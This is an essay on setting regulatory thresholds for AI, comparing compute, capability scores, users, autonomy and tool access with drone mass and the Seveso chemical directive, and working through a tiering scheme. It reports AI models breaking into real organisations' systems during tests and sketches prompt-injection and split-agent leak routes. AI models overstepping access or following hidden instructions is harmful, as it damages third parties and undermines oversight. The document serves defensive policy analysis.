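An agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs of tools and 4,060 groups of three, too many for most businesses to check by hand. Checking the whole agent for three properties is much quicker. But a business can split the work between agents. One could read the inbox and save a summary, and another could read that summary and post updates on the web. If the business treats the summary as trustworthy, each agent has only two of the three properties, but together they can leak the inbox. The inspector therefore has to look at the whole system, as with clusters of small computers under the old export controls.

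### Browsers and command lines

A browser belongs to all four classes because an agent can use it to read a newspaper, edit a shared document, transfer money or send a tip to the police. A command line, which runs typed instructions on a computer, is just as general. If an agent's tool list includes either one, the other entries add little information about what the agent can do.

General-purpose tools make up 14% of the tools in Stein's sample but 45% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involve the ability to act. Stein contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, whose purpose and risk are clear, with a browser, which can download a necessary file or malware. Stein expects monitoring public lists of tools to stop being useful if agents come to write their own tools as they need them.

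Even a narrow tool may have wider access than its name suggests. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees install without permission, quotes a warning in the MCP specification that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". An MCP server on someone's own computer normally runs with that person's permissions, so a tool called "read calendar" could delete their files if the server's author is careless or malicious. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that login credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

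Limits on destinations and amounts are more informative than a list of tools. A browser that can open only three company websites is a fairly narrow tool. An agent that can make at most 20 payments a day, of up to $50 each, can lose at most $1,000 a day through those payments. A spending limit has a unit, as a drone's weight does, and the bank can enforce it without trusting the agent's owner. But it measures only direct financial loss, not the harm an agent could do by spending $50 to rent a server for an attack.

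Banning tools by name would achieve little. Tang and colleagues found at least one alternative for 98.5% of tools, and 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail. A rule would have to describe a function, such as sending messages outside the organisation, and apply to anything that performs it.

### Checking what an agent can really reach

Customers usually decide what to connect a model to, so duties based on access have to apply to the organisation that deploys the agent. That organisation may be a dentist's office with no security staff. The developer can help by supplying restrictive defaults and keeping a record of changes.

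An inspector can often read an agent's permissions from its settings files, even when the agent isn't running. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it depends on how people respond to approval prompts. But some agents keep additional settings in each project's folder, and the detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* checks only the files in the user's profile, so it misses tools that a project adds. Attackers and owners can also edit the files. An owner could remove a payment tool before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

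Settings can also be wrong by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a set of records from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of access, and found no other cases as serious.

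Tiering those tests by their stated permissions would have put them in the lightest tier. A record of the connections the agents actually made, which a firewall outside the agent can keep, would have revealed the error. Regulators could require such records for agents that can act irreversibly or contact strangers, and compare them with the declared permissions.

The same permissions become more dangerous as models improve. With access to a command line, a weak model may delete the wrong folder, while a strong one may break into another company's network. A system based on access alone would put both agents in the same tier. It would also do little about deliberate attackers, who can run an open-weight model on their own machines and give it every permission they have.

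## The cases compared, and a tiering scheme worked through

Tool access doesn't measure how capable a model is, and the other candidate quantities have similar gaps. The table compares all seven quantities on the six questions and includes drone mass for reference.

| Quantity | When someone can know it | How easy it is to measure | Whether outsiders can check it | How closely it follows harm | How it drifts | Cheapest way under the line |
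|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone mass | At the design stage | Very easy | Yes, with a kitchen scale | Closely for falls, poorly for spying and attacks | Hardly at all for falls | Build a lighter drone, which also hits less hard |
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly easy, harder with reinforcement learning | Only with the developer's or data centre's help | Loosely | The same amount buys more capability each year | Distil or fine-tune someone else's model |
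| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Easy, but companies share no common text | Only with access to the base model | Loosely, since it misses later training | The same loss goes with a stronger model each year | Raise the loss on purpose |
| Capability scores | After training, or partly during it | Hard, and the setup changes the score | Yes for released models, by invitation for others | Closely for misuse | Models outgrow tests within months | Train the model to refuse, or test less |
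| Company size | Before training | Easy | Yes, through audited accounts | Loosely | Dangerous skills spread to smaller companies | Live on investors' money and sell nothing |
| User numbers | After launch | Fairly easy, once the law defines a user | Roughly, from traffic estimates | Closely for harms that add up, poorly for attacks | Slowly, as people rely on AI more | Change which users count |
| Autonomy level | At installation | Hard, and the scales differ | Only from logs | Loosely, unless tool access is known too | Users and vendors can change it overnight | Add approvals that nobody reads |
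| Tool access | At installation | Easy for narrow tools, hard for browsers | Partly, from settings and firewall records | Closely for accidents and data theft | The same tool does more in a stronger model's hands | Split the work between agents |

No AI quantity in the table is both available early and closely tied to harm.

The cases show that companies will redesign a product to stay under a threshold if the saving is large enough, as DJI, Nvidia and several banks did. The benefit to the public varied. A lighter drone is safer and a smaller bank does less damage when it fails, but the H20 chip was still very good at running AI models. In most cases regulators later added another quantity, such as a camera, memory bandwidth or revenue. The thresholds did not all become outdated in the same way. The old limits on bank reports and computers became too strict, while compute thresholds let stronger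 models through each year and also cover more developers than legislators intended.

### Why mass worked for drones

Mass had three advantages for the FAA's task force. A physics formula links it to one kind of harm, that link doesn't change from year to year, and anyone can weigh a drone. Even DJI's experts, who thought the 250-gram limit was far too strict, used the same kind of formula.

Nobody has such an equation for AI. The drone weight limits that members of the public suggested in 2015 differed by a factor of about 1,100. *How to Catch a GPU* lists thresholds for total training compute from 10²² to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 100,000. The range is this wide partly because some proposals would license training and others would ban it. Still, a disagreement that wide about drones would be hard to sustain, because someone would run a drop test.

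Training compute and autonomy level lack all three advantages. Pretraining loss accounts for improvements in algorithms, but it has no fixed link to any one harm and outsiders can't easily check it. Capability scores are more closely linked to harm, but the tests become less informative over time and companies hold the best evidence internally. Revenue is easy to check but is a weak indicator of any particular danger.

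User numbers and spending limits come closest to mass, because each tracks one kind of harm fairly consistently and outsiders can check it. Neither helps against someone who wants to build a weapon, just as mass doesn't help against someone who wants to spy with a drone. Mass seems like a general measure of a drone's danger mainly because the task force calculated only one of the dangers.

### Seven rules for setting a threshold

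Legislators should name the harm before they choose a quantity, because one compute threshold can't track both new skills and existing ones. Companies have a similar problem with their own thresholds, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes as ad hoc and poorly justified. The paper separates cyber and biological risks, which have specific routes to harm, from automated AI research, which could make several other dangers worse. It proposes a way to turn each company's wording into a numerical minimum that an auditor can check.

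Quantities measured early should trigger a closer look, and those measured later should determine the duties. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach by letting providers rebut the presumption it bases on compute. Bommasani and colleagues would also use compute only as a first filter, and *Beyond Training* calls it a useful pre-screen that does not govern what happens after training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for nearly the opposite, pausing AI development at a compute threshold and using broad capability tests only to recalibrate that threshold, because tests for known dangers can't reveal unknown ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds capability criteria poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal. This is a good reason not to exempt developers from every duty when their models do well on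 tests. A developer above the compute threshold could still have to protect its model from theft and report incidents.

Regulators should use an average over time rather than a measurement from a single date, because companies will otherwise shrink temporarily for that date, as banks did. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes adapting bank safety rules to AI, recommends averaging over weeks or a few quarters because AI changes much faster than banking. A dangerous test result could still trigger tighter controls immediately.

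Every threshold also needs a review date and someone with the power to replace the quantity it measures. American officials raised the limit on computer exports seven times between 1994 and 2002 before they changed the formula in 2006. In AOPA's *FAA finalizes drone registration recommendations*, Jim Coon, who represented the pilots' association on the drone task force, said that "we need to be prepared to make adjustments as we learn more", but the American registration threshold is still 250 grams.

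How often a regulator needs to review a threshold depends on how quickly it drifts. A regulator who can tolerate a twofold error would have to revisit a threshold based on METR's time horizons every 3.6 months and, at the central estimate of algorithmic progress, one based on training compute about every eight months. The number of developers above a fixed threshold also changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would increase 16-fold in the two years that the FRONTIER Act would allow between reviews.

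Safety equipment shouldn't count towards the total that sets a system's tier. Propeller guards count towards a drone's weight in America, but the European Commission rightly leaves testing out of a model's training compute. By the same reasoning, a program that checks an agent's commands shouldn't count as an extra tool. The exemption has to be narrow, or developers will describe ordinary reinforcement learning as safety training. Excluding only work that leaves the model unchanged would prevent most of this mislabelling.

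Regulators should look for bunching just below a threshold. It is easy to see in drones, where manufacturers build 249-gram models to stay under a 250-gram limit, but detecting it in AI takes some arithmetic. Suppose 40 models used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About one of them should fall within 10% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If five did, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 400. A regulator can do this calculation only if developers below the threshold also report their figures, perhaps from a tenth of it upwards.

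Finally, a law should state the purpose of its threshold and prevent other uses, such as the flight rules later based on the 250-gram registration threshold for drones. Mehta suggests protecting the data that companies report with penalties for using it outside its stated purpose and an expiry date that forces legislators to vote again to keep the system. The same safeguards could apply to a threshold.

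### Adding fractions under the Seveso directive

A limit on each item doesn't catch a large number of small ones, such as a swarm of drones or a cluster of computers. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III, deals with this problem for chemicals by adding up the quantities of different substances as fractions of their thresholds. Most dangerous substances have two thresholds in tonnes, one for a lower tier of duties and one for an upper tier.

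According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), authorities normally inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. They also have to draw up emergency plans for the area around an upper-tier site. A site with several substances belongs to a tier if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the amount of a substance on the site and each Q is that substance's threshold for the tier.

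The European Union sets lower and upper thresholds of 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine, and of 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic category of chemicals. A site with 60 tonnes of bromine and 10 tonnes of a chemical in that category is below both upper thresholds. But the stricter duties still apply, because the quantities, each divided by its upper threshold, add up to more than 1 (60/100 + 10/20 = 1.1). The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives the example of a company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. Each has a lower threshold of 5 tonnes, so the sum is 1.6 and the company can't avoid the lower-tier duties by dividing its stock between the two.

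Inspectors do the sum three times, for dangers to health, for fire and explosion, and for damage to the environment. The site enters a tier if any of the three sums reaches 1. Suppose it has 6 tonnes of chlorine, which counts towards all three sums at a threshold of 10 tonnes. It also has 15 tonnes of a less toxic chemical with a threshold of 50, and 35 tonnes of a water pollutant with a threshold of 100. The health sum is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the environmental sum is 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. The site stays outside the directive, even though adding all three chemicals together would give 1.25, because the water pollutant doesn't make a toxic cloud more dangerous to people.

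The directive uses the largest amount likely to be on the site at any one time, with no exemption for a brief excess. This is the reverse of the rule for banks, and it makes sense because a tank can leak on the one day it is full. AI oversight needs both methods, since an average suits user numbers, where the harms from widespread use build up over months, while an agent's permissions should be measured at their widest.

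The sum still puts some sites in the wrong tier. Authorities can correct some false positives by deciding that a site needs no outside emergency plan, usually because an accident couldn't spread beyond its fence. False negatives are harder to correct. *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025) describes sites below both tiers that could have an accident equivalent to a major one.

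### Sums, products and maximums for AI

Two toxic gases can poison the same people in the same accident, so it is reasonable to add them. Training compute and user numbers don't combine into a single harm in this way, so adding them can rank models badly. Suppose a regulator divided a model's compute by 10²⁶ and its users by 45 million, and added the results. The most harmless of the following three models would score highest by a wide margin. A video generator with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and eight million users would score 0.68. A payment agent with 2 × 10²³ operations and two million users would score 0.05, and a small model that is very good at hacking, with 5 × 10²³ operations and no registered users, would score 0.005.

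Even compute alone doesn't add up the way chlorine does. Five tanks of 2 tonnes hold as much chlorine as one tank of 10, but five models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each can't do what one model trained with 10²⁶ can. Test scores don't add up either. Adding does work where the units and the harm are both the same. The American rule on data centres already adds up the processing performance of all the chips, and a regulator could add up the daily spending limits of all the agents a company runs.

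Mehta multiplies instead. His measure for models that a company uses internally is

compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. His example is a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that about 400 researchers use inside their company. It gets 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so the product is 3.15 × 10²⁵. In his illustration the top tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, which would leave the model below it. But the company hasn't fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so Mehta takes the upper end of each estimate, 0.85 and 0.25. The product rises to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the model enters the top tier. A company that wants a lower score therefore has a reason to disclose more.

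Multiplying makes sense for accidents, since a powerful model that nobody has connected to anything does little damage. But one factor near zero brings the whole score close to zero, even if the others are high. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had almost no users, so strict multiplication might have rated it as nearly harmless just before the break-in. To address this, Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models.

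Toh and Jain rate a system separately on capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a low score on one scale can't cancel a high one on another. For example, an agent that works for long periods with authority over outside actions is at level 3 on their 0-to-4 autonomy scale, which moves it towards the top tier even if its capability is moderate.

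A maximum produces more false positives. If each of four independent ratings wrongly flagged 5% of harmless systems, the maximum would flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. As a compromise, the Seveso method suggests combining quantities only within each kind of harm and letting any one kind trigger the strict tier.

### Five invented systems

The systems below are invented, but the internal model's size and its 400 users come from Mehta's example. The last column is a judgement about which tier each system deserves, and all the error counts depend on it.

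| System | Training compute | Company revenue | Users | What it can do | Deserved tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | 400 staff | High hacking scores; works unattended with a command line | Strict |
| Distilled model | 5 × 10²³ | $20 million | Unknown, since anyone can download it | High hacking scores; comes without tools | Strict |
| Payment agent | 2 × 10²³ | $50 million | 2 million | Low hacking scores; browses the web and spends up to $200 a day for each user without asking | Strict |
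| Video model | 5 × 10²⁵ | $800 million | 8 million | Low scores on dangerous skills; no tools | Light |
| Office chatbot | 7 × 10²³ | $20 billion | 3,000 staff | Answers questions about leave and expenses; no tools | Light |

The payment agent belongs in the strict tier because of its scale. If an attacker hid instructions on a popular shopping page and reached 1% of the agent's users in a day, those users could lose up to $4 million. The video model could still make convincing fakes, so it would need rules on marking its output, but the light tier can include those rules.

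The combined scheme has two steps for each of three harms. A simple screen determines which companies have to come forward. The strict duties then apply to any company that fails a closer test for at least one harm.

| Harm | Screen | Test for strict duties |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | The developer plans to use more than 10²⁵ operations, or publishes a model that exceeds a set score on a public benchmark | The model scores above a set level on dangerous skills, without its safeguards if people can download it |
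| Accidents by agents | The agent can act irreversibly or contact strangers, and has more than 100,000 users | People or programs that check its actions miss more than 10% of planted mistakes |
| Mass reliance | The service has more than a million users | It averages more than 45 million users over six months |

The next table applies each rule to the five systems. A cross marks an error, and the last two columns count false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

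| Rule for the strict tier | Internal model | Distilled model | Payment agent | Video model | Office chatbot | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Strict | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Strict ✗ | Light | 1 | 2 |
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Strict | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Light | Light | 0 | 2 |
| Very low pretraining loss | Strict | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Light | Light | 0 | 2 |
| High hacking score | Strict | Strict | Light ✗ | Light | Light | 0 | 1 |
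| Revenue above $500 million | Strict | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Strict ✗ | Strict ✗ | 2 | 2 |
| More than a million users | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Strict | Strict ✗ | Light | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy Level 4 or 5 | Strict | Light ✗ | Strict | Light | Light | 0 | 1 |
| Tools for irreversible actions | Strict | Light ✗ | Strict | Light | Light | 0 | 1 |
| Mehta's product | Strict | Light ✗ | Light ✗ | Light | Light | 0 | 2 |
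| Toh and Jain's maximum | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict ✗ | Light | 1 | 0 |
| Combined scheme | Strict | Strict | Strict | Light | Light | 0 | 0 |

The eight single-quantity rules make four false positives and 13 false negatives. Seven of the rules miss the distilled model, partly because distillation separates a model's ability from its own training compute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. The revenue rule does worst, with four errors in five cases. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a size threshold misses a small but important developer and catches a big company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

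Some of these results are generous. The video model passes the loss test only because loss on text doesn't apply to it. The user count would miss all three hazardous systems if the threshold were 45 million users instead of one million. Mehta designed his product for internal models and added separate triggers for dangerous test results, so the distilled model and the payment agent are outside its intended scope. Toh and Jain use their tiers to govern who may access a model, and don't give a number for compute. The error in their row depends on the assumption that 10²⁵ operations would put a model in the strict tier whatever its test results.

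### How the combined scheme reaches its answers

The compute screen catches the internal model at the planning stage, so the regulator can ask about security before training starts and require tests of dangerous skills before any of the 400 researchers use the model. The same screen catches the video model, which scores low on those tests and moves to the light tier, so the false alarm means a few weeks of testing for its developer. The screen for agents catches the payment agent. Nobody checks payments under $200, so every planted mistake of that size gets through and the strict duties apply. No screen catches the office chatbot.

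The distilled model is the awkward case because criminals can download it as soon as a regulator can. The regulator can run the public benchmark on the day of release without asking anyone, but the strict tier would then allow it only to warn likely victims and ask websites to remove the files, not to recall the copies. The scheme works properly only if the developer runs the tests before publishing, which a start-up in another country may not do. The scheme could easily have a false negative in practice, although it has none on paper. Screening is also a large job, since public sites host millions of models, as Toh and Jain note, and many are slightly altered copies of others.

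Classifying all five systems correctly is weak evidence for the scheme, because it was designed with those five in mind. A simpler rule would also classify all five correctly if it put every system with either a high hacking score or tools for irreversible actions in the strict tier. But that rule has drawbacks the example doesn't show. Someone would have to test every new model for dangerous skills, and the strict tier would include every agent with a web browser, even one that a single person uses to book dentist appointments. The scheme uses screens and user numbers to avoid these problems.

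It is also easy to invent a system that defeats the scheme. An agent with 90,000 users, each of whom lets it spend $10,000 a day, falls below the 100,000-user line. Its users could lose up to $900 million a day, more than twice the $400 million at stake with the payment agent. The regulator could fix this by adding up spending limits instead of counting users, as Seveso inspectors add up tonnes. But it would still need the user count for agents that contact strangers and spend nothing, so the scheme would have to track one more number.

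### What the extra accuracy costs

The combined scheme needs six measurements and seven thresholds, even before that repair, whereas a compute rule needs one of each. Companies can dispute each threshold or keep their systems just under it. If each of the three harm tests wrongly flagged 5% of harmless systems, and the errors were independent, about 14% of harmless systems would end up in the strict tier. The accident test can miss agents it should catch, because the regulator has to correctly measure all three of an agent's tools, user numbers and planted-mistake results. If each measurement were right 90% of the time, again independently, the test would catch only about 73% of those agents.

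Seveso gives some idea of the workload. The European Commission counted 11,059 sites in 2022, 43% of them in the upper tier. From 2019 to 2022, authorities inspected an average of 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year and scheduled inspections of the others based on hazard assessments. As of 2022, they had not tested 21% of the emergency plans in the previous three years, mostly because of the pandemic but also because they lacked staff and money. These regulators are experienced, and their tiering rule is simple. An AI regulator would probably have fewer systems in its strict tier, but each test takes weeks and may be out of date within a year.

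As with the class marks on drones, companies could do most of the sorting before a product reaches its owner. The model's developer would report compute and test results, the company that builds an agent would state what its tools can do, and the business that installs it would check only whether it had changed the settings. The owner of the office chatbot would only have to read two labels, with no forms to fill in.
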